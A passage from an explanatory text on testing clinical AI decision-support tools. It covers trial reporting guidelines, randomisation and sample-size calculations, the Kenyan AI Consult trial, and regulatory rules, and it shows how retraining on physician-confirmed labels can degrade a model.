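Three reporting guidelines cover these stages. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, is for small live studies and has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. SPIRIT-AI is for the protocol of a randomised trial, the plan that researchers write before it starts. CONSORT-AI is for the report of the finished trial, and Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, explain its 14 items. Their requirements overlap a good deal:

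| | DECIDE-AI | SPIRIT-AI | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version used, with the date, reason and effect of every change | Version planned, and whether earlier studies tested the same one | Version used, and any change during the trial |
| Inputs | Where the data come from, how staff enter them, handling of missing or poor data | Planned handling of data, including any minimum quality | How researchers obtained the data, how much was missing, what they did about it |
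| Physicians and output | Training, how the output appears, how often users agreed and why they departed from it | Expertise needed, and how the output should feed into decisions | How the output did feed into decisions, and any departure from the plan |
| Errors | Definition, frequency, causes, effect on care | Plan for finding and analysing errors, or a reason for having none | Results of that analysis, or a reason for having none |

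The rules on inputs matter because an eligible patient may not have the data the trial requires. If the 62-year-old man had no oxygen reading, the tool might be unable to give a score. Researchers who require complete readings before randomisation can leave him out of the trial. If they discover the gap after randomisation, Liu and colleagues treat him as excluded from the analysis, which the trial report must disclose.

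A trial can satisfy all three guidelines without measuring how many wrong suggestions physicians correct. DECIDE-AI includes agreement between users and the tool, which has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. CONSORT-AI covers analysis of the tool's errors, but researchers may omit it if they justify this. A trial meant to estimate the correction rate also needs a reference standard for a sample of patients, including some for whom physicians accepted the tool's suggestion.

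SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI add items to the general SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010 checklists, both of which have since been updated. According to *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, the 2025 versions have a new section on open science and put more weight on harms and on describing the intervention. A team starting a trial now has to combine the new checklists with AI items written for the old ones.

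### Whom to randomise

Radiologists in the German screening programme chose when to use the tool, so the examinations read with it may have differed from those read without it. Researchers can remove that choice by randomising patients, clinicians or whole clinics.

Randomising individual patients requires the smallest sample, but the same physician then sees a suggestion for one patient and none for the next. If the tool teaches her to think of clots more often, she will also do so for patients in the control arm. This contamination usually makes the two arms look more alike than they should. But a physician who has come to rely on the tool may examine control patients less carefully, which would make the tool look better than it is.

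If researchers randomise clinicians, each one works either with the tool or without it throughout the trial. Some contamination remains, because colleagues talk to each other and hand patients over at the end of a shift. Randomising clinics removes most of it, but trials usually include few clinics, and chance may put the better ones in the same arm. In both designs, staff who enrol patients may know which arm a patient will join and, consciously or not, enrol different kinds of patients in each. Researchers can limit this by having someone who does not know the allocation enrol the patients.

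### Which outcome to count

A trial that measures accuracy needs the fewest patients, but it needs a reference standard in both arms. This is difficult for the clot tool because physicians order scans partly based on its suggestion. The arm with the tool would probably have more scans and therefore more diagnosed clots, including small ones that might never have caused trouble. A count of diagnosed clots would then favour the tool even if no patient benefited. To avoid this, researchers would have to scan or follow up patients in both arms by the same rule.

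A process outcome records what clinicians did, such as how soon they ordered a scan. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* summarises a trial of 20,506 patients in which machine-learning prompts raised the share with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Process outcomes are common enough to measure and change quickly when a tool is introduced, but a change in what clinicians do may not improve patients' health.

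Patient outcomes need no such link. The same review describes a study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. But most patients in an ordinary clinic recover whatever the software suggests, so such outcomes are rare and a trial needs many patients to detect a change in them. For the clot tool, a sensible main outcome might be death or a clot diagnosed after discharge within three months, with accuracy as a secondary outcome.

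### How many patients

Suppose that 2.0% of patients have a bad outcome without the tool, and that researchers want to detect a fall to 1.5%. With a conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.020 and p₂ is 0.015. This gives about 10,800 patients per arm.

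The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes because some clinicians get better results than others. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 if their outcomes are no more alike than those of patients of different clinicians to 1 if they are identical. If researchers randomise clinicians who each see m patients, they have to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. With 100 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

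| Unit randomised (ICC 0.01) | Design effect | Patients per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Clinicians with 100 patients each | 1.99 | 21,500 | 215 |
| Clinics with 1,000 patients each | 10.99 | 118,600 | 119 |

Large clusters are inefficient because each further patient from the same clinic adds little new information. Recruiting more clinicians is better than asking each for more patients.

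Contamination also raises the number of patients needed. If a fifth of the control patients received the tool's full benefit through their physicians, the control rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%, and a trial that randomised patients would need about 16,400 per arm instead of 10,800.

A trial with an accuracy outcome needs far fewer patients. Detecting the rise in the illustration, from 80 to about 90 clots found in every 100, takes about 196 patients with a clot in each arm, or some 1,960 breathless patients, before any allowance for clustering. This helps explain why so many studies measure only accuracy, but the larger trial measures the outcome that matters to patients.

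### Keeping the version fixed

If a tool changes halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two different tools. Vasey and colleagues accept changes during a small live study if researchers make them safely and report them, because the aim is to arrive at a good version. In a comparative trial, they consider changes questionable unless the protocol provides for them, and note that some researchers would forbid them entirely. It makes sense to settle the version and the threshold in the small study, then test a locked model in the comparative trial.

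The tool may still need an update during a long trial, for example if a hospital changes its laboratory equipment. The protocol should specify what the maker may change, which test the new version must pass before use, and how the analysis will treat patients seen before and after the update. Because both arms run at the same time, researchers can compare the patients treated under each version with control patients from the same weeks. If the tool retrained itself during the trial, the result would not apply to any single version. Liu and colleagues left this kind of continuous learning out of CONSORT-AI because in 2020 they knew of no tangible example in health care.

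Tools built on another company's language model are harder to lock. In the Kenyan trial described next, the researchers fixed the model release and kept the instructions under version control. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies at random, to 0.1, which is low but not zero, so the same entry could produce slightly different advice at different times.

### The Kenyan trial

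Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most consultations are with clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult software sends what the officer types into the record to a language model, without the patient's identity, and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer may ignore. The tool mainly checks the officer's work rather than making first suggestions, because it comments on diagnoses and treatments already entered. The safety-net alert in German breast screening does the same with the radiologist's reading.

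Researchers studied the software in use before randomising anyone. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined its uptake between February and October 2024, drawing on information from 42 staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) then covered 39,849 visits in the same network, where a nearly identical tool was associated with fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

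The randomised trial followed from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the analysis. The model was the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

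The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which arm each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event independently, without knowing the arm or seeing the tool's advice, so the reference standard did not depend on the tool. A third physician decided if they could not agree.

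| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in feverish patients | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

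An odds ratio below 1 means that the event was less likely with the tool. All four intervals include 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

In the first row, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the figures were 90 and 585. If failures were more common for other reasons at clinics where most patients were in the tool's arm, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but a result that changes direction with the method of analysis is weak evidence either way. The researchers' estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their statistical model pulls the clinics'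 results towards each other, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

Agweyu and colleagues translate the adjusted result into five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, with a design effect of 1.5 and a target of 9,000 patients. With the same design effect, a trial of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Outside statisticians calculated that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths could need more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend their own trial.

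The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the tool's arm and 29 in the control arm, and left them out of the analysis. These 90 were a small share of the 9,691 patients, but the comparison is based on 196 failures, so a high failure rate among the missing could have shifted the result. Contamination between the arms seems to have been limited. A configuration error gave some control officers access to the tool, and the team recorded 45 violations before fixing the error. Officers in the two arms also worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other.

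The clearest gains were in the written record. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes, all statistically significant. The panel was rating what officers had written, and the software let them copy its advice into the notes. A better note may reflect a better decision, or just a fuller description of a decision the officer would have made anyway. The University of Birmingham presented the trial as showing improved clinical decisions, but the measures of specific care, such as antibiotic choice and blood pressure treatment, did not improve.

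The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully follow at least 723 alerts that the panel considered sound. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. This under-reliance may be one reason why good advice did not produce a measurable benefit. However, officers could have been right to follow some advice only in part, since they had the patient in front of them and the panel had only the record.

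Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. The researchers call the assistance safe in the paper's summary, but that claim is stronger than their discussion supports, where they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that they had not set in advance a margin of harm to rule out.

One limit is that the clinics already audited their care and gave officers feedback, which left less room for improvement, and rural or public clinics might have gained more. Another is that the patients were mostly young and had infections or other common complaints, and the trial excluded emergencies. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda Health. OpenAI, which makes the model, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyze the trial.

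### Emergency physicians who stopped opening the tool

Officers in Kenya received advice without asking for it, but physicians in an emergency department had to open the software themselves and did so less and less. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. For four weeks, one unit of a busy hospital emergency department had the system while a parallel unit worked as usual. The trial included 1,138 patients.

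Reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the share of inappropriate outputs reaches about 5%. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). With one unit in each arm, an effect of the system would also be hard to distinguish from a difference between the units.

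Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four-week study. Within a shift, each additional hour on duty was associated with 28% lower odds that a physician would open it (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that ratio stayed constant, a physician with a 50% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but crowding later in the shift could produce the same pattern, and the fall over the four weeks may be due more to fading novelty.

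Declining use makes an effect on patients much harder to detect. Suppose a tool lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% among patients for whom the physician opens it, and does nothing for the rest. A trial needs about 24,400 patients per arm if physicians open the tool for 68% of patients, and about 132,000 if they open it for 30%. The increase may be smaller if physicians open the tool when it helps most. In the emergency trial, the odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Researchers should therefore measure use in the small live study, over full shifts and beyond the first few weeks, before they set the size of the main trial.

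### Consent and device rules in the United States

A US trial of a tool like the clot detector needs approval from an institutional review board, the US term for a research ethics committee. Physicians as well as patients may be participants, since researchers collect data on how physicians respond to suggestions. Vasey and colleagues took this view of small live studies. The Kenyan team obtained written consent from both clinical officers and patients. The team told patients that software with AI might assist the clinician, but did not tell them which arm they were in.

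Patients normally have to give informed consent. In a trial that randomises physicians, a patient who refuses can keep his data out of the study but may still see a physician who uses the tool. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) allows a board to waive or alter consent under five conditions, as counted by Lachman Consultants, a regulatory consultancy. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver, and, if it uses identifiable data, be impracticable without data in that form. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers must inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

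A silent run could often meet these conditions. Meeting them would be harder in a live trial of the clot tool, because a wrong suggestion could send home a patient with a dangerous illness. The tool would also cause more false alarms, and many of the patients affected would be exposed to radiation from an unnecessary scan.

Separate federal rules (21 CFR part 812) govern trials of devices not yet lawfully marketed for the use under study. If a device poses a significant risk, the FDA must approve an application for an investigational device exemption before the trial begins. Significant-risk devices include those that are substantially important in diagnosis and could seriously endanger a participant. Trials of other devices need the review board's approval and must meet fewer requirements for consent, monitoring and records. The company or institution responsible for the trial first judges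 the risk, and the board or the FDA can disagree. The clot tool would probably count as significant risk.

Some diagnostic devices are exempt from most of part 812, though their studies still need ethics review and consent. To qualify, according to the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), the testing must be non-invasive, involve no risky sampling and put no energy into the body. Software that reads vital signs meets these conditions easily. Researchers also must not use the device for diagnosis without confirmation by "another, medically established diagnostic product or procedure".

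When a tool only suggests a category, the safer reading is that a physician's agreement alone does not count as confirmation. The condition refers to *another* procedure, and a judgement she forms after seeing the suggestion is partly a product of the device under test. In the illustration, physicians accept 60 of the tool's 100 wrong suggestions, and their agreement would "confirm" all 60. There is still a case for counting agreement, because a physician's examination is an established way of making a diagnosis and she may reject the suggestion.

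A scan of the lung arteries would confirm a positive suggestion. Negative suggestions are the harder cases, since a physician who agrees may order no further test. Researchers could meet the condition more convincingly by requiring the usual diagnostic work-up for every patient, whatever the tool suggested. That would protect patients but remove much of the tool's influence on care, which the trial is supposed to measure. A sponsor in doubt can ask the FDA before starting the trial.

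In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so the researchers filed no equivalent application. They still had approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients.

### Clinical investigations in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical investigation as any systematic study in people that assesses a device's safety or performance. If the maker needs the study to obtain European certification, the sponsor must submit an investigation plan to each member state involved, and an ethics committee must review it. For non-invasive devices in classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor can usually start once the state has validated the application, as long as the ethics committee has not objected. A class III device also needs the state's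 authorisation. The clot tool is class III on a literal reading of Rule 11, so its makers would have to wait for that authorisation before starting.

The rules are lighter when researchers study a certified tool within its intended purpose. The sponsor has to notify the member states 30 days before the study starts only if it adds invasive or burdensome procedures to normal care. Follow-up by telephone would not usually be burdensome, but scanning every patient to establish a reference standard probably would be.

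Consent rules are stricter than in the United States. Ethics committees usually waive consent for research on existing records and require it for data that researchers collect as care proceeds, as Marti-Bonmati and colleagues note for cancer imaging. For clinical investigations, the regulation has no general waiver for studies of minimal risk. In an emergency, researchers may obtain consent afterwards if the patient cannot give it in time and might benefit directly. A breathless patient who can still talk and understand would not meet these conditions, so a trial that randomised emergency physicians would need staff to seek consent around the clock.

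ISO 14155, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2020, sets out good practice for clinical investigations of medical devices. It covers the investigation plan, risk assessment, investigators' qualifications, monitoring, and the recording of harm. Compliance is voluntary, but the regulation follows the same approach and authorities generally expect sponsors to apply the standard.

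Both the standard and the regulation require investigators to record device deficiencies, which include malfunctions, errors in use and inadequate performance. The sponsor must report a deficiency to the authorities if it could have led to a serious adverse event had someone not intervened. If the tool suggests that a patient has no clot, but the physician orders a scan anyway and finds one, the case may be reportable even though the patient was not harmed. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% will miss some clots even when it works as its maker intended, so the investigation plan must define which wrong suggestions count as deficiencies.

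## What goes wrong when the tool learns from physicians' answers

The easiest data to collect for retraining a tool are the labels that physicians confirmed after seeing its suggestions. Retraining on them creates a feedback loop that can make the tool worse with each version, even though a physician has approved every label.

### How an accepted error becomes a training label

Suppose the man of 62, whose score was 0.34, is breathless because of heart failure. The tool wrongly suggests a clot, the physician accepts, and "clot" goes into his record. Some months later the maker extracts the record for training, with "clot" as the label for his inputs. Training fits the model's scores more closely to the labels, so the new version gives patients like him a higher score. Some similar patients who scored just below the threshold of 0.20 now score above it, and the tool suggests a clot for them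 too. If physicians accept those suggestions, the next batch of labels contains more of the same error.

In the illustration, physicians accept 60 of the tool's 100 errors, and the maker receives these back marked as correct. Physicians also wrongly revise 45 correct suggestions, so the maker receives 105 wrong labels per 1,000 patients, compared with 65 from physicians working without the tool.

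The 60 accepted errors probably do more harm than the same number of physicians' own mistakes. Physicians' mistakes depend partly on tiredness or a missed chest sound, so they are scattered among patients, and training tends to average them out. The tool's errors depend on its inputs, so patients with similar readings get the same wrong label, and a new model easily learns that pattern.

In a real department, false alarms would be corrected more often than missed clots. When the tool suggests a clot, the patient usually gets a scan, which exposes a false alarm, but a patient whom the tool wrongly clears may go home without one. Patients with missed clots are therefore likely to stay recorded as healthy, and a tool trained on those records would learn to miss more clots.

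### Error from one version to the next

A rough calculation shows how the error could develop. If e is the share of the tool's suggestions that are wrong, then

next error = (1 − c)e + o(1 − e) + 0.035

The term (1 − c)e is the share of labels that are wrong because physicians accepted a wrong suggestion, and o(1 − e) is the share that are wrong because they changed a correct one. The 0.035 is the error the model adds by reproducing its labels imperfectly. It comes from assuming that the maker trained the first version on the answers of physicians working alone, who are wrong for 6.5% of patients, and got a tool that is wrong for 10%.

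The assumptions are crude: each version trains only on the latest confirmed labels, label errors and learning errors add up without cancelling, and c and o are the same for every kind of mistake the tool makes.

| Illustration: per 1,000 patients | Wrong suggestions | Wrong confirmed labels | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 105 | 91.5% |
| Second version | 140 | 127 | 90.1% |
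| Third version | 162 | 139 | 89.3% |
| Fourth version | 174 | 146 | 88.9% |
| Eventually | 189 | 154 | 88.4% |
| Eventually, if c falls to 0.20 | 340 | 305 | 89.9% |

Over successive rounds of training, the tool's error rate rises from 10% to 14.0%, 16.2% and 17.4%, and settles near 18.9%. At that level, the errors physicians correct in each round equal those added by their wrong revisions and by training. If physicians come to trust the tool and correct only 20% of its errors, its error rate settles near 34%.

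Meanwhile, the acceptance rate barely changes. If the maker tested each version against the confirmed labels, the measured accuracy would just be the acceptance rate, about 90% for a tool that is right for 66% of patients. The tool with 340 errors would even score higher than the one with 189, because physicians check it less.

Physicians would have to correct 80% of wrong suggestions to keep the error from rising above 10%. At that rate they would also match their unaided accuracy, since their labels would be as good as the ones the maker started with. If they accepted every suggestion, c and o would both be zero and the error would grow by 3.5 percentage points with every version, without levelling off.

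Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, reached a similar result outside medicine, for models that train partly on the output of earlier models. They proved that a loop can add at most (m + k)/m times the bias that a single round of training adds, where people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. The recursion has the same form when o is zero. With c at 0.40, the error settles at 0.035/0.40, or 8.75%, which is 2.5 times what one round of training adds. Both results rely on a steady supply of human answers that the model has not influenced, which is hard to guarantee if physicians always see the suggestion first.

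### Simulations on intensive care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop using data from 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died, and the model used 47 features to predict which ones. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may give palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient does die. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the same concern about decisions to stop treatment, because the patient's death then seems to prove that treatment was futile.

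The simulation therefore changed the label of such a patient from "survived" to "died", updated the model on the altered records, and repeated the process. The false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, was 0.2 at the start. It rose with each update when the simulated doctors believed every prediction.

The speed of the rise depended on how the researchers updated the model. The worst method, and the closest to continuous learning, was a small adjustment based only on the newest batch of patients. Refitting the model on the past year alone was also among the worst. The rise was slowest when each update used all the data, including the original records, which no prediction had influenced. Earlier work on the same hospital had recommended refitting on the past year because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. The method that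 adapts best to changing data may therefore be among the most vulnerable to a feedback loop.

The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even though the boundary between "will survive" and "will die" had shifted. After every update, the researchers also reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.2 on the accumulated data. Some survivors in those data were now labelled "died", so the measured rate stayed at 0.2 there while it rose on test patients with their original labels.

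The false positive rate rose less when the simulated doctors trusted the model less, following it between 50% and 90% of the time. Letting trust fall as the model's errors increased helped with one type of model but not with another. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, and its central assumption is severe, since few patients die only because a model predicted they would. But a wrong diagnosis can enter the record simply because a physician accepts it.

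The same team varied the choices made by the tool's maker in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They trained neural networks of different sizes on the Boston records up to 1998, updated them on each year's data and tested them on the next year's. In most runs, every false positive became a label, compared with 60% in the illustration.

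- A threshold chosen to maximise the F1 score, a common summary of sensitivity and positive predictive value, gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score gave 0.09, and the model performed better on average after 2002.
- With an initial false positive rate of 0.2, larger networks deteriorated faster than simple logistic regression, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 0.1 the size made no clear difference.
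- Frequent small updates did no more damage than a few large ones as long as the researchers kept all the old data. When they discarded old data, frequent updates were much worse.

In another comparison, a model with a false positive rate of 0.2 deteriorated less than a model with a rate of 0.1, when half of the first model's errors were corrected before they became labels and none of the second model's were. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels. But the second model's stricter threshold removed only the errors near the cut-off, while the corrections were spread at random over all of the first model's errors. This result favours human review, although real physicians don't correct at random and are more likely to miss the tool's hardest cases.

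The researchers also tried to find the corrupted labels afterwards. On personal income data, three detection methods beat chance at finding randomly changed labels, but did less well with labels changed by the model's errors. On credit risk data, none of them beat chance at finding labels changed by the model's errors. This makes sense, because the model treats its own past errors as correct. Adam and colleagues add that asking clinicians after they have seen the prediction is unreliable, since it may have biased them, and that a silent run cannot reveal error amplification because nobody acts on the output.

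### When treatment changes the outcome

A tool's correct warnings can also bias its future training data. If it warns that a patient is likely to die and doctors respond by saving the patient, the record shows dangerous readings followed by survival. A model trained on many such records underestimates the danger of those readings.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data on 130,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They varied, from zero to 75%, the share of correct warnings that both changed a patient's care and prevented the outcome, and reset the threshold after each update to keep sensitivity at 90%.

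| Scenario | Result in the 2022 version | Range published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death | After one retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 when 5% of correct warnings saved the patient | 9% to 39% of specificity lost |
| Building a model for death after a model for kidney injury has been in use | Specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of correct kidney warnings worked, and to 0.54 when 50% did | 8% to 15% of specificity lost |
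| Using both models at once | With doctors acting on 75% of correct warnings, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy lost |

The published ranges come from ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). In the second scenario, preventing a kidney injury sometimes prevents a later death, so using a model that predicts kidney injury can spoil the training data for a future model that predicts death. In the third, acting on one model's warning changes the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction out of date.

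Specificity fell by more than a third, which is surprisingly steep when only one correct warning in twenty saves a patient. Part of the loss may come from another assumption. The researchers also changed the outcome of 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, to represent neglect by doctors who trusted a low score. To catch 90% of all recorded deaths, the threshold must then fall low enough to include some patients who looked healthy, which creates many false alarms. Performance stabilised after two or three retrainings, much as it does in the recursion.

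Vaid and colleagues regard diagnostic models as immune to this failure, because treatment cannot change what a patient had on arrival. That would hold for the clot tool if its labels came from scans. If they came from follow-up, a patient whose clot was treated in time might look like one who never had a clot. Triage tools like the one Levin and colleagues studied are more exposed, because the outcomes they predict, such as admission, depend on the care that follows the triage level. Even a model immune to this failure can still learn from its own wrong suggestions if physicians accept them.

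### A test with rates from a real ward

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, examines whether such losses occur in practice with CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of patients' deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers followed up 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and a review of the records. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and those who agreed were more likely to act.

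The researchers then retrained models under a range of conditions, using values informed by their observations on the ward. In the condition closest to those observations, alerts prevented about 10% of the outcomes they predicted. Each retraining then changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

This supports the simulations on the direction of the effect but not on its size. In the work by Vaid and colleagues, half that rate of successful warnings lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 in a single retraining. The smaller loss in Toronto is only partly reassuring, because the AUC stayed flat in the 2020 simulation while false alarms multiplied, and 100 alerts at one hospital give only a rough idea of how often warnings work. The hospital also did not put a retrained model into use, so the Toronto result is a simulation with realistic inputs. Like the work by Vaid and colleagues,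 it concerns prevented outcomes. None of these studies tested whether errors that physicians accept degrade a retrained classifier on a real ward.

### Good models that look bad, and the reverse

Treatment distorts the measurement of a model as well as its training. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors acting on the warnings of a published model. The more often the doctors acted and the better the treatment worked, the lower the model's AUC appeared, although the model had not changed. In a further simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made the observed sensitivity about 40% too low and the positive predictive value about 65% too low. A maker who took these figures at face value might update or withdraw a model whose apparent decline was caused by successful treatment.

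*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours get a poor prognosis, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them, even though it would help them because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

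Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 live for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 live that long with radiotherapy but only 25 without it. Under the new policy 15 more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A model retrained on the new records would predict even worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours.

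Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the centre previously treated everyone alike and the model uses only one yes-or-no feature. They also show that a model is useless for decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, because it can stay well calibrated only if its use has changed nothing.

Using data from before the tool was introduced does not entirely solve the problem, because many hospitals already used simpler warning scores and doctors acted on them. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations of a new model can give paradoxical results if they ignore such systems. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* shows that updating a score that already drives treatment introduces bias.

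### Whose answers the tool learns from

A maker that collects comments through a feedback form hears only from physicians who fill it in. A maker that learns from revisions can have the same problem. The averages in the illustration would fit a department where half the physicians accept every suggestion, and the other half correct 80% of wrong suggestions and wrongly revise 10% of right ones. All 85 revisions would then come from the second half, so the maker would learn nothing about how the first half classify patients, and might count their acceptances as agreement. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, and calls her acceptances nearly uninformative.

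Singh and colleagues propose weighting each physician's answers by an estimate of their competence in each field. They concede that experienced clinicians may share a bias, for example from the same regional training, and that the weighting would amplify it.

It is also not obvious which physicians are best. In Yi and colleagues' ear study, even the professors were wrong more often than right when they rejected the tool's answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which warnings from an AI auditor were meaningful. Although they used the same guidelines and transcripts, their agreement was only slight to fair, and the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement served as the reference. A tool would probably behave differently depending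 on which urologist it learned from.

### Revisions for reasons other than error

Clinicians often override software without meaning that it is wrong. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types. The emergency department examples in this table are invented.

| Type of override | Example with the clot tool | What a maker might wrongly conclude |
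|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he has stopped taking his blood thinner, which is not in the record | Readings like his usually mean a clot |
| Judgement | The physician weighs the same facts differently | Possibly nothing, if she is right |
| Workflow | Her shift is ending, so she enters "cause unknown" and leaves the diagnosis to a colleague | The tool should have been less certain |
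| Protocol | Local rules require "suspected clot" for everyone who has had recent surgery | Surgery makes a clot more likely than it does |
| Capability | A junior physician is unsure and enters the more cautious category | The tool's suggestion was wrong |

Of the five types of revision, only the judgement override is direct feedback on the tool's reasoning. All five look the same in a log, though, because physicians don't record which type applies.

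Singh and colleagues are most concerned about clinicians' capability. Their example is a recommendation for an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions in heart failure. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline because they have never prescribed it, a system that learns from their choices will treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It is hard to reverse because clinicians can't accept a recommendation they no longer see. The clot tool could fail the same way if junior physicians regularly replaced a correct but unusual category with a familiar one.

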